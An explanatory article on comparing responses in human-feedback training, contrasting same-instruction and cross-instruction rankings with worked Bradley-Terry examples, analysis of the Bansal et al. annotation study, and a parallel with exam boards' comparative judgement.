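# Ranking responses to the same instruction or to different instructions in human feedback

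## Two ways of asking people to compare responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes responses to instructions, annotators judge the responses, and a training algorithm shifts the model towards the kind of response the annotators favoured. Most projects collect these judgements as comparisons, since people often find it easier to pick the better of two texts than to score one. The two texts nearly always answer the same instruction. For example, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs.

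Annotators can also compare responses to two quite different instructions, which changes what they have to judge and what a model can learn from the comparison.

### The two protocols

An instruction together with one response to it makes an instruction-response pair. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, define both protocols over such pairs. In a conditional ranking, the annotator sees one instruction I and two responses to it, and returns one of three verdicts:

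c(I, R₁, R₂) ∈ {R₁, R₂, Equal}

In a joint ranking, the annotator sees two instruction-response pairs and picks between the pairs:

h(Iₐ, Rₐ, I_b, R_b) ∈ {(Iₐ, Rₐ), (I_b, R_b), Equal}

"Equal" covers both equally good and equally bad. The definition of h allows the two instructions to be the same. If Iₐ = I_b, the annotator compares two responses to one instruction, and h gives the same result as c. A conditional ranking is therefore a special case of a joint ranking, and one dataset can hold both. In practice, "joint ranking" refers to the case where the instructions differ, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) calls a cross-prompt comparison.

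Bansal and colleagues give the example of an instruction to list four fruits other than apple. One response is "pear, plum, mango, grape". Another is "apple, pear, plum, grape", which breaks the condition. In a conditional ranking, the annotator compares these two lists, and the one without apple wins. A second instruction might be to suggest things to do at the beach, and a response to it might be "wear sunscreen and do not litter", which is sound advice but not a list of activities. In a joint ranking, the annotator might have to choose between this advice and the fruit list that includes apple.

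Bansal and colleagues told their annotators to decide whether response A answers instruction A better than response B answers instruction B, rather than to choose between fruit and beaches. By this test, the flawed fruit list plausibly wins because three of its four items are valid, although it lost its conditional ranking. The annotator needs a standard of quality that applies to both tasks, which isn't necessary for a conditional ranking.

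### From verdicts to scores

A comparison of two responses can't be applied directly to a third, so training usually relies on scores from a reward model, which takes an instruction and a response and outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing the final layer, which normally produces words, and training the rest to output a score.

The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the verdicts. Write s(a) for the score of item a. The chance that an annotator prefers a to b is then

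P(a preferred to b) = exp(s(a)) / [exp(s(a)) + exp(s(b))] = σ(s(a) − s(b)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the difference between the scores enters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises −log σ(s(winner) − s(loser)) over the collected comparisons. If the reward model already puts the winner ahead by 1, that loss is 0.31; if it puts the winner behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. The correction is thus largest where the model has the order wrong.

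Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, does not use a separate reward model. It scores a response by the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under a fixed reference model, then puts that score into the Bradley-Terry formula. Training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. DPO uses conditional rankings, while Joint Preference Optimization (JPO), a variant by Bansal and colleagues, also accepts joint ones.

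The Bradley-Terry formula can be used whether or not the instructions match. Statisticians have long used it to rate sports teams, and Sun and colleagues treat each instruction-response pair as a team. They derive the formula from three assumptions: every pair has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on two pairs follows a logistic distribution. None of these assumptions requires a shared instruction, but the last may not hold equally well across instructions. An annotator who likes cooking and dislikes tax law may favour any response about cooking. In a conditional ranking, that liking applies to both responses and cancels out, but in a joint ranking it can decide which response the annotator prefers.

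### What conditional rankings cannot detect

Because only differences matter, conditional rankings leave part of the score undetermined. Suppose a reward model gives the correct fruit list a score of 2 and the list containing an apple 0.5. For the beach instruction it gives a proper list of activities 1 and the advice about sunscreen −1. Now add 3 to both beach scores, making them 4 and 2. The Bradley-Terry formula gives these chances before and after the change:

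| Comparison | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fruit list preferred to flawed fruit list | Conditional | 82% | 82% |
| Beach activities preferred to sunscreen advice | Conditional | 88% | 88% |
| Correct fruit list preferred to beach activities | Joint | 73% | 12% |
| Correct fruit list preferred to sunscreen advice | Joint | 95% | 50% |
| Flawed fruit list preferred to beach activities | Joint | 38% | 3% |
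| Flawed fruit list preferred to sunscreen advice | Joint | 82% | 18% |

The change leaves both conditional rows the same but alters all four joint rows. The model now scores the sunscreen advice as highly as a correct fruit list, and no number of conditional rankings would reveal the mistake. The added constant is an instruction offset. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences between responses to the same instruction if they differ only by some function of the instruction, f(x).

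The offset is not always worth knowing. Rafailov and colleagues also show that two reward functions that differ only in this offset lead to the same best model under the usual RLHF objective, which rewards high scores and penalises drift from the starting model. Someone who only wants better answers to each question can therefore ignore the offset, and researchers have often fixed it by convention. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that normalised the average reward to zero for every prompt. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by one constant, so that responses written by their labellers averaged zero.

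The offset matters when someone compares scores across instructions, for instance to discard every response below a fixed threshold. Conditional rankings leave one constant undetermined for each instruction. Joint rankings that link all the instructions, directly or through other instructions, leave only one undetermined constant, which is shared by every score and so doesn't affect comparisons between them.

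### Agreement and decisiveness

Studies of the two protocols rely on two measures. Agreement is how often two annotators, or an annotator and a model, give the same verdict on the same comparison. Decisiveness is the share of comparisons in which the annotator picks a winner rather than a tie. High decisiveness doesn't prove good judgement, since an annotator could pick every winner by tossing a coin. But it does affect how much training data is available, because the standard loss needs a winner and a loser. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, therefore dropped every "equal" verdict before training their reward model on rankings.

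The agreement rate between two annotators depends on how ties are counted. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 comparisons. They pick the same winner in 48 and opposite winners in 12, and both call a tie in 10. In the other 30, one calls a tie and the other picks a winner, with each annotator calling 15 of those ties. Each has then called 25 ties, so both are 75% decisive. The last column gives the agreement expected from two annotators who choose at random, calling a tie a quarter of the time and otherwise picking either side equally often.

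| Rule for ties | Agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| A tie matches only another tie | 58% | 34% |
| Half credit when only one annotator calls a tie | 73% | 53% |
| Drop every comparison in which either calls a tie | 80% | 50% |
| A tie matches any verdict | 88% | 72% |

Researchers use all of these rules. Bansal, Dang and Grover gave half credit. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported agreement with and without ties. Leaving ties out raised agreement between humans on the first turn of the test conversations from 63% to 81%, but it also raised chance agreement from 33% to 50%, so much of the gain reflects the easier test. The most lenient rule has the largest effect. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two AI judges agreed on 30.5% of verdicts in one set of comparisons,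 and on 86.5% when a tie counted as agreement with any verdict.

Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, divides the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance, so 0 means chance level and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction can be large. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of AI judges on software-tool tasks, average agreement of 79.1% between judges corresponded to a kappa of only 0.419. Kappa doesn't remove the effect of ties either. For the two annotators above, it is 0.36 when a tie has to match a tie and 0.60 when ties are excluded. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in model responses, also cautions that its eight AI judges differ greatly in how often they call ties, which alters both raw and corrected agreement.

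The percentage can also change with how far apart the items are and, when the judge is a language model, with what counts as a tie. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest. Pairing responses across instructions may well change the mix of hard and easy comparisons, in which case a gap between conditional and joint agreement is partly a gap in difficulty. To test language model judges, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order of the answers swapped, and recorded a tie whenever the verdict flipped. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. A low tie rate for such a judge partly measures its resistance to the order of presentation, which differs from a human's willingness to choose a winner.

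### How many comparisons a dataset allows

The protocols also differ in how many comparisons they can draw from the same material. Among n instruction-response pairs there are n(n − 1)/2 possible comparisons, but conditional rankings can use only those between responses to the same instruction. With 1,000 instructions and two responses to each, there are 1,000 possible conditional rankings and 1,998,000 possible joint ones. With one response to each instruction, there are no possible conditional rankings and 499,500 joint ones.

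Joint rankings are useful when each instruction has only one response, because collecting them requires no new text. Bansal and colleagues point to languages with few speakers, such as Kalamang, where it is hard to collect several responses to every instruction. The alternative is to produce more responses per instruction, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Four responses to an instruction give 6 conditional comparisons, and nine give 36.

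But the gain is smaller than the large totals suggest. Half a million comparisons among 1,000 items still concern only 1,000 scores, and many of them repeat much the same information. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same prompt were so correlated that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Each label also costs money, and a joint ranking requires the annotator to read a second instruction.

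Real datasets therefore contain only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons. According to Sun and colleagues, reward modelling typically has about N/2 comparisons for N pairs, so each pair appears once. By contrast, they cite a public leaderboard that ranks 130 chatbots from more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 for each chatbot. One comparison per pair is too few to estimate a separate score for every pair. A reward model instead predicts scores from the text, so it can apply what it learned from one pair to similar pairs.

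### Ratings

A third option is to have annotators rate each response on its own. Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a scale from 1 to 7 and then turned the ratings into rankings, so a response rated 5 ranks above one rated 4. This method needs only n ratings to rank n instruction-response pairs, even when the instructions differ, but responses with the same rating are tied. For example, two very bad responses may both get a 1, although an annotator who sees them together can often say which is worse.

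In the 2023 study, ratings and rankings also disagreed in 58% of comparisons for human annotators and 59.4% for an AI annotator. These figures include cases where one protocol produced a tie and the other a winner, so the share of outright reversals must be smaller. Even so, the two protocols disagree too often to use one as a substitute for the other.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, compared the two methods more closely, though outside language models. They had 15 experts both rate and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The comparisons produced more consistent orderings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Annotators use a numerical scale differently, some more generously than others, and direct comparison avoids much of that variation.

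However, the experts compared landscapes only with landscapes and figure paintings only with figure paintings. The resulting scores had arbitrary units and could not be used to compare a landscape with a figure painting. This is the same problem as the instruction offset. Zhao and colleagues solved it by using paintings with close agreement among the experts' ratings to fix the scale. Direct comparisons between landscapes and figure paintings could in principle also have linked the two categories, but would have required experts willing to make such comparisons.

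## An annotation study that used both protocols

Bansal and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two protocols by having people and a language model judge the same responses both ways. They released their paper in 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 in the Findings of ACL, a venue for language-processing research. Some of the figures differ between the two versions, and the researchers explain how they scored ties only in the first.

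### The material and the annotators

The responses came from two existing datasets. TL;DR contains posts from the discussion site Reddit, each with two summaries. Anthropic-Helpful contains single requests to an AI assistant, each with two responses. For example, one user asks which coffee bean is better for a morning roast, and another asks how to attract more hummingbirds to the yard. After removing repeated instructions, Bansal and colleagues had about 11,800 posts and 12,800 requests.

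For the conditional rankings, annotators compared the two responses to each instruction. For the joint rankings, the researchers picked one of the two responses at random and paired it with the response picked for another instruction in the same dataset, so summaries were compared only with other summaries. Both protocols had the same number of comparisons. Because the pick was random, a response that had won its conditional ranking could be paired with either another winner or a loser, and the study's main results come from these pairings.

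GPT-3.5, a cheap OpenAI model, judged about 50,000 comparisons for $100. The researchers recorded a tie if its verdict flipped when they swapped the order of the two responses, as Zheng and colleagues had done. Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, judged each of another 2,000 comparisons. The workers had to pass a qualification exam first, and most were in the United States or Canada.

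Bansal and colleagues report spending $720 on the human verdicts and paying more than $18 an hour. That allows at most 40 hours of work for 4,000 verdicts (two for each comparison), or an average of at most 36 seconds each. A joint ranking on TL;DR requires reading two Reddit posts as well as two summaries, so some annotators probably skimmed.

### What the annotators had to decide

The form for human annotators has them judge which response better answers its own instruction, as described in the paper's text. But the form's final question is which "instruction, response pair" they prefer, and an annotator could take this wording as permission to favour the more interesting instruction. The form also directs annotators to rely on their own preference in the end.

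The prompt for GPT-3.5 is looser. It adds a second instruction to the conditional prompt, but the first sentence still refers to the preferred output "for a given instruction". GPT-3.5 then has to choose the better response, but it is not told to judge each response against its own instruction. The closest guidance is a definition of accuracy as factual consistency with the instruction and the input. GPT-3.5 could have followed this prompt by choosing the better-written text and paying little attention to how well either response carried out its instruction.

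The criteria also differed: GPT-3.5 had to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, while people judged whether a response was helpful, natural and factually accurate. Bansal and colleagues describe these as the same dimensions, but a polite refusal to answer could do well on the first list and badly on the second. People could also answer "equally good/bad", whereas GPT-3.5 had to choose one of the two outputs.

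### Agreement

The two versions of the paper give these agreement rates:

| Dataset | Protocol | Two people (2024) | Two people (2025) | People and GPT-3.5 (2024) | People and GPT-3.5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Conditional | 69% | 69% | 63% | 63% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | Conditional | 70.1% | 70.1% | 62% | 72% |
| TL;DR | Joint | 62% | 62% | 60% | 60% |
| Anthropic-Helpful | Joint | 74.8% | 68.8% | 71% | 71% |

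In the published table, agreement between people averages 69.5% for conditional rankings and 65.4% for joint ones (62% and 68.8%), a gap of about 4 percentage points. The published text instead gives the joint average as 68%, which would make the gap 1.5 points. That number is probably left over from the 2024 table, where the joint figures were 62% and 74.8%, an average of 68.4%. Two entries changed between the tables, one by 6 points and the other by 10. Both changes are larger than the gap between the protocols, and the published paper doesn't explain them.

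Nearly all of the gap comes from TL;DR, where agreement fell by 7 points, compared with 1.3 on Anthropic-Helpful. If each of the four rows uses 500 of the 2,000 human comparisons, each agreement figure has a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two figures has a standard error of about 3. In that case, the drop on TL;DR is probably real, but the drop on Anthropic-Helpful could easily be due to chance.

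According to the appendix of the first version, Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one annotator chose "equal", which raises these percentages. Two annotators choosing at random would then agree at a rate of ½ + t²/2, where t is the share of ties each of them calls, or 50% with no ties and 54.5% with 30% ties. Even assuming no ties, which gives the lowest chance rate, agreement on TL;DR was only 19 points above chance for conditional rankings and 12 points for joint ones. Asking people to compare summaries of different posts reduced above-chance agreement by more than a third.

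The figures for people and GPT-3.5 are not directly comparable with those for two people, because the researchers merged the two human verdicts into one before comparing them with GPT-3.5's. A response won the merged verdict if both people picked it, or if one picked it and the other chose "equal". If they picked different winners, the merged verdict was a tie, and GPT-3.5 got half credit for naming either response the winner. This may help explain why GPT-3.5 seems to agree with people on Anthropic-Helpful slightly more often than people agree with each other.

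GPT-3.5's agreement with people was only 3 points lower for joint rankings than for conditional rankings on TL;DR, and 1 point lower on Anthropic-Helpful. The loose prompt evidently did little harm on average, but a judge that simply prefers well-written text would also agree with people fairly often.

Agreement between newer models and people does not greatly exceed the conditional figures. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) combined the verdicts of three models on responses by a large and a small Llama model to 100 instructions, and the combined verdicts matched those of human annotators in 74% of cases. Both the annotators and the judging models favoured the large Llama model in about two thirds of cases, so they would have agreed 54% of the time by chance.

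No one appears to have repeated the joint half of the study with a newer judge. Recent work has improved the procedure but still compares only responses to the same instruction. For example, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had four models from the GPT, Claude, GLM and Qwen families judge pairs of responses to the same prompt in both orders, and gave three human annotators a "tie" button. It is therefore unknown whether today's models, though far more capable in general, would judge across instructions better than GPT-3.5 did.

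### How often the annotators named a winner

One might expect annotators to give up more often when the instructions differ. GPT-3.5 did not, at least not consistently. Bansal and colleagues list how many of its verdicts remained after they removed ties, which gives its decisiveness under each protocol:

| Dataset | Comparisons per protocol | Winners, conditional | Winners, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
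| TL;DR | 11,800 | 7,200 (61%) | 7,700 (65%) |
| Anthropic-Helpful | 12,800 | 9,400 (73%) | 8,500 (66%) |
| Both | 24,600 | 16,600 (67%) | 16,200 (66%) |

Joint rankings produced more winners for summaries and fewer for general requests, and the totals are nearly the same, so either protocol would yield about as many usable labels for training data. The decisive rates of 61% to 73% are not very impressive, because a judge that tossed a coin for every query would give matching answers in both orders half the time and so would count as 50% decisive.

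Annotators jointly ranked pairs of responses that were both chosen or both rejected in the conditional rankings. They preferred one response in 71% of these comparisons and declared a tie in 29%, averaged over both datasets and both kinds of annotator. Conditional rankings cannot provide these judgments, so the joint rankings add new information.

The human part of that 71% depends on how the researchers handled disagreement. If they used the merged verdicts here too, merging changed the share of ties. In the earlier example, two annotators were each decisive in 75 of 100 comparisons. Their merged verdicts would be decisive in 78, because in the 30 cases where only one annotator called a tie, the merged verdict is the other's pick. In 12 of the 22 merged ties, neither annotator would have called a tie.

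### What a tie means

The tie category thus covers at least four situations: two good responses, two bad ones, disagreement between people, and a model that is sensitive to order. Many methods nevertheless treat a tie as evidence that two items have the same quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this assumption on three datasets from chatbot arenas, where users compare two chatbots' answers to the same query and the results update each chatbot's rating. Draws made up 30–40% of the contests. Ignoring them when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 1–3%, whereas including them should have helped if a draw meant that the two chatbots were equally good.

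The same paper found ties to be 1.37 times as likely for very easy queries and 1.35 times as likely for highly objective ones. This makes sense because two chatbots of very different ability can both name the capital of France. A tie between responses to the same instruction may therefore be better evidence about the instruction than about the responses.

This gives joint rankings a possible use, as an example from Bansal and colleagues shows. A human annotator judged two summaries of a post about a pizza customer equal because both contained the necessary information and were easy to read. The usual training loss cannot use such a tie. In a joint ranking, the annotator preferred a summary of a post about a cheating husband to one of the pizza summaries because it seemed more accurate. The joint ranking therefore placed the pizza summary relative to another summary, although the preferred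 summary had lost its own conditional ranking.

How often a language model calls a tie also depends heavily on the model and the prompt. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models as judges of arguments. Mistral-7B called ties in up to 92% of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step. Larger models called fewer ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn contests a tie and missed many of the ties that people had reported.

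GPT-4.1 named a winner more often than a rival method that scored responses by the facts they contained, but this is not in itself evidence of better judgement. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on the winner in 2,298 contests and picked the opposite winner in 1,102, while the rival method agreed in 1,862 and picked the opposite winner in 817. When both people and the method named a winner, GPT-4.1 therefore contradicted people 32% of the time and the rival method 30% of the time. The 71% from the joint rankings is likewise not in itself evidence of better judgement.

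### When a chosen response meets a rejected one

Some joint rankings compared a response that had won its conditional ranking with a response to another instruction that had lost its own. The previous winner failed to win 48% of these comparisons. It lost 19% and tied 28% (the one-point discrepancy is presumably due to rounding). Bansal and colleagues conclude that people and language models judge a response differently depending on what they compare it with. They cite research on consumer choice, where such context effects are well established.

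This conclusion doesn't follow from the figures. A conditional win shows only that a response beat one other response to the same instruction. That response can still lose to a response to a different instruction, even if every response has a fixed quality and the annotators never make a mistake.

Suppose responses A and B answer one instruction, C and D answer another, and the quality of all four is independent and follows the same distribution. If the winner of the first pair is compared with the loser of the second, the loser comes out ahead only when C and D are the best two of the four. Each of the six possible pairs is equally likely to be the best two, so a rejected response should beat a chosen one in 1/6 of cases, or 17%, even with no context effect.

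Among the comparisons that had a winner, the observed rate was about 27% (19 out of 71). This is higher than the calculated 17%, but that calculation assumes that responses to different instructions are equally good on average, which is unlikely. Some questions are easier to answer well, some posts are easier to summarise, and an annotator may like some topics more. These differences are instruction offsets. If they are large, the winner of a joint ranking depends mostly on which instruction has the better responses. That instruction is as likely to be the rejected response's as the chosen one's, so the expected rate approaches 1/2.

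We can estimate the values in between by treating the quality of a response as the sum of two normally distributed parts, one shared by all responses to the instruction and one specific to that response. The first column of this table gives the standard deviation of the shared part divided by that of the specific part.

| Spread between instructions, relative to spread between responses | Rejected response beats chosen one |
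|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 40% |
| Very large | Close to 50% |

A ratio of 1 reproduces the observed 27%. The true ratio would have to be somewhat higher, because annotators call ties in the closest comparisons, where reversals are most likely. If a judge calls a tie whenever the difference in quality falls below some threshold, a ratio of about 1.5 matches the observed wins, reversals and ties.

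The ties also suggest differences between instructions. If instructions made no difference, a chosen and a rejected response would usually be further apart in quality than two chosen ones, and so would tie less often. Responses of the same status tied in 29% of comparisons. On that assumption, the threshold model predicts ties in about 19% of comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response, but the observed rate was 28%. With a ratio of 1.5, the model predicts ties in 32% of same-status comparisons and 29% of comparisons between a chosen and a rejected response, close to the observed rates.

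### Noise in the verdicts

Random error is another explanation that requires no context effect. People often change their minds about the same comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in only 68% of them. The researchers then kept only the comparisons in which a participant had called one response "much better", because the "slightly better" verdicts were too unstable.

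If each verdict has the same chance of being wrong, 68% consistency implies an error rate of 20%, since two verdicts match when both are right (64%) or both are wrong (4%). That rate may be too high for the responses in the study by Bansal and colleagues, where one of the two was often plainly bad, but a lower rate would be enough to explain the observed reversals. A reversal depends on two conditional verdicts and one joint verdict, and an error in any of the three can produce a reversal. With an error rate of 10% and no difference between instructions, the expected share of reversals rises from 17% to 29%, slightly above the observed 27%. At an error rate of 20%, it would be 38%.

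Different people may also have given the conditional and joint verdicts. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption in reward modelling that one annotator's label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 60% of people prefer A to B, two annotators drawn at random will disagree 48% of the time, even if each is perfectly consistent. A reversal then reflects a difference between people rather than a change in anyone's standards.

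Random error and differences between instructions almost certainly both contributed, and a context effect may have as well, but the study's design cannot separate them. Showing that a verdict depends on context requires comparisons that form a loop. For example, an annotator might prefer A to B in a conditional ranking, B to C in a joint ranking, and C to A in another joint ranking, which no fixed scale of quality allows. But Bansal and colleagues entered only one response to each instruction in the joint rankings, so A and B, which answer the same instruction, could not both appear there. Their conditional and joint verdicts therefore cannot form such a loop, and any reversal they observed fits some fixed ordering of the responses.

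A better test would jointly rank both responses to each instruction against the same items from other instructions. If annotators prefer response A to response B directly, A should also do at least as well as B against those items. Repeating some of the comparisons would show how many exceptions to expect from noise, and only exceptions beyond that number would be evidence of a context effect.

### What the explanations add

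Bansal and colleagues also asked human annotators to explain some of their verdicts. In the paper's main example, a user says that a dog is scratching but has no fleas, and asks what else could be the cause. Response A says that fleas are the most likely cause, but that there are many others and a vet should examine the dog. Response B says that the dog may have dry skin and suggests a bath. Although the user had ruled out fleas, the annotator preferred A because it mentioned possible causes and a visit to the vet.

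A second user asks for chili recipes. Response C offers to help and asks what kind of chili the user wants. Response D claims to have no cooking experience, then adds that its programming lets it answer cooking questions. The annotator preferred C because it asked a reasonable clarifying question, and found D contradictory.

In the joint ranking of the two losing responses, B beat D because B at least answered its question. The two conditional verdicts leave six possible orders of the four responses, and the joint verdict rules out three of them. That verdict also makes sense on a single scale of quality, since a doubtful suggestion about a dog's skin is more useful than a confused refusal.

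The annotator seems to have applied much the same test in the conditional and joint comparisons, namely whether the response gave the user something they could use. The conditional explanations already praised A for answering the query and criticised D for saying it couldn't help. The researchers argue instead that the annotator based the joint verdict on accuracy, which the conditional explanations had not emphasised.

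The annotator's reasons shift more clearly in one of the reversals. An atheist asks Reddit about dating a devout Christian, and another user complains that a fiancée never gives gifts on special occasions. For the gift post, the annotator rejected the longer summary in favour of a more direct one that was easier to read. In the joint ranking, the rejected summary beat the better summary of the dating post because it gave a fuller picture of the author's feelings. Although the reasons differ, the verdicts are compatible with a single order in which both summaries of the gift post are better than both summaries of the dating post. The gift post may also be more about feelings, which would give any summary of it an advantage on that criterion.

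The best evidence for a context effect is an example about garlic, which Bansal and colleagues present only as a case of one winner beating another. A user asks what to use garlic for, and the response recommends soups, salads, stews and rice. In the conditional ranking, an annotator called this a relevant answer, in contrast to a nonsensical rival. In the joint ranking, where it lost to a detailed response about burning paper in a fireplace, an annotator wrote that it did not answer the query and only provided a few facts. If the same person wrote both explanations, the stronger competitor apparently raised their standard. But this is a single example, and two different annotators may have written the explanations.

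### Instructions that are too different

Bansal and colleagues expect joint rankings to break down when the instructions have little in common. Their example compares a response to "how to cook fried rice?" with a response to a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi. Good responses would be a recipe for the first and quite possibly a refusal for the second. An annotator's choice between them would mostly reflect how the annotator weighs helpfulness against harmlessness, rather than how well each response was written. The researchers suggest measuring how similar two instructions are before deciding whether to compare their responses.

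The study didn't test this limit. It compared summaries only with other summaries, and the other dataset consists of ordinary requests for help. Within that narrow range, similarity between instructions didn't obviously make the task easier. Agreement between people fell by 7 points on TL;DR, where every instruction is to summarize a post, but hardly changed on Anthropic-Helpful, where the requests are far more varied. One possible reason is that TL;DR requires more reading. An annotator can take in two short questions at a glance, but has to read a post to tell whether its summary is accurate. Another possible reason is that responses in Anthropic-Helpful differ more in quality. For example, one response to a question about where ice cream was invented is "No, but it's the official dessert of New Mexico!", and an annotator can reject that in favour of a decent answer on almost any subject.

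So the similarity of the instructions may matter less than whether the annotator can judge each response against the demands of its own task, including its difficulty. The form Bansal and colleagues used does not mention difficulty. A mediocre summary of a rambling post could be a greater achievement than a good summary of a simple one, so two annotators could reasonably disagree about which "better answers" its instruction.

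Restricting comparisons to similar instructions also has a drawback. If annotators compare recipes only with recipes and refusals only with refusals, the two groups stay on separate scales, like the landscapes and figure paintings in the study by Zhao and colleagues. A chain of intermediate instructions could connect them. Annotators could compare a recipe with advice on kitchen safety, that advice with advice on household chemicals, and the advice on chemicals with a refusal to explain how to make a poisonous gas. Each step would be easier to judge than a direct comparison between the two ends, but errors would add up along the chain, and at some point an annotator would still have to decide how a good refusal compares with a good answer.

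## Examiners comparing scripts from different papers

Exam boards also need to compare answers to different questions. If this year's paper is harder than last year's, the board should lower the mark required for each grade, so that equally able students still get the same grade. The most reliable way to measure a difference in difficulty is to have some students sit both papers, or to put some of the same questions in both. With live exams this is often impossible, partly because reused questions don't stay secret. Boards can instead ask experienced examiners to compare students' work on the two papers. A paper is in effect a long instruction and a student's script is a response to it, so the examiner is ranking responses to different instructions.

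Researchers have sometimes run this exercise with papers whose relative difficulty they already knew, so they could check whether the examiners were right as well as whether they agreed with each other.

### How comparative judgement works

In comparative judgement, a judge sees two scripts with the marks removed and picks the better one. In *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025), researchers at Ofqual, England's exam regulator, describe two ways of turning these choices into equivalent marks.

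In one method, judges compare each script with several others, and the Bradley-Terry model uses their judgements to give the scripts from both papers quality scores on a single scale. The researchers then fit a line for each paper relating marks to quality scores. If 30 marks on the old paper and 27 on the new one correspond to the same quality score, the new paper is 3 marks harder at that level.

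A newer method, called simplified pairs, skips the quality scores. Benton, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating*, explain that each script then needs only one comparison, so judges can cover many more scripts in the same time. The researchers, who worked at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, fit the equation

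P(new script preferred) = σ(β₀ + β₁d),

where d is the new script's mark minus the old script's mark. The chance is 50% when d = −β₀/β₁. If that value is −3, judges treat the new paper as 3 marks harder. The constant β₀ reflects the difference between the two papers' offsets.

Both methods assume that judges allow for the difficulty of the questions. If judges simply prefer the script with more correct answers, 30 marks on an easy paper will look as good as 30 marks on a hard one.

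### The bias towards easier papers

In the late 1980s, England and Wales were about to introduce GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. In some subjects, pupils would choose between papers of different difficulty that led to some of the same grades. *Setting comparable standards on examination papers of differing difficulty* (Cresswell and Good, 1987) tested whether examiners could set fair standards for such papers. The study used experimental exams in history and physics, each with four papers of increasing difficulty. In each subject, eight examiners in two teams of four chose the lowest mark that deserved each grade. The examiners had to allow for the papers' difficulty, but they didn't compare scripts in pairs.

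The table shows what percentage of students reached the same grade on an easier and a harder paper, using the two teams' pooled standards.

| Papers and grade | History, easier paper | History, harder paper | Physics, easier paper | Physics, harder paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, grade F | 47% | 38% | 72% | 87% |
| 2 and 3, grade F | 55% | 46% | 98% | 74% |
| 2 and 3, grade C | 8% | 6% | 11% | 3% |
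| 3 and 4, grade C | 43% | 23% | 46% | 19% |
| 3 and 4, grade A | 11% | 3% | 10% | 3% |

In nine of the ten comparisons, more students reached the grade on the easier paper. Another 99 results come from students who took three papers and so could get a grade from both an easier and a harder combination. The grade was higher on the easier combination in 27 of these results, higher on the harder one in 6, and the same on both in 66.

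The two physics teams nevertheless agreed closely. For grade C, one team required 59 marks out of 100 on paper 3 and the other required 60, and both required 46 out of 85 on paper 4. Yet more than twice as many students reached grade C on paper 3 as on paper 4. Agreement between judges doesn't show that they have allowed properly for difficulty, because they may all make the same mistake. Agreement rates for joint rankings of model responses have the same limitation.

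Cresswell and Good thought that the examiners were reluctant to demand a much higher share of the marks on easy questions than on hard ones. In the physics example, the required share fell only from about 60% to 54%. They also distinguished two ways of reading a student's work. An examiner can treat the script as an artefact and look for certain qualities in it, whatever the question was, or treat it as a response and judge how well it answers that particular paper. Only the second approach can allow for difficulty, but it requires knowing how much the question helped or hindered the student. Examiners can't tell this from the scripts alone, because if few students show a skill, the question may have made it hard to show, or the students may lack it.

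Good and Cresswell (1988), in *Grade awarding judgements in differentiated examinations*, concluded that boards should not rely solely on examiners' judgement to make standards comparable. Later researchers often cite the article as evidence that examiners can't compensate for difficulty. Benton and Bramley (2015), in *The use of evidence in setting and maintaining standards in GCSEs*, object that these researchers read too much into the article. The papers differed far more in difficulty than one year's exam usually differs from the next, and the examiners had no experience with the new system. They also had to judge whether a script deserved a grade rather than which of two scripts was better, and that requires an absolute standard. In *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality*, history and physics judges were more confident in their relative judgements than in their absolute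 ones, but their relative judgements were also far from perfect when the marks were close.

Benton and Bramley also cite a study of teachers who estimated how many barely proficient students would answer each question correctly. The estimates were often far off, but they correlated at 0.78 with the questions' actual difficulty. People may therefore be better at judging which of two tasks is harder than by how much.

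### Tests against a known difference

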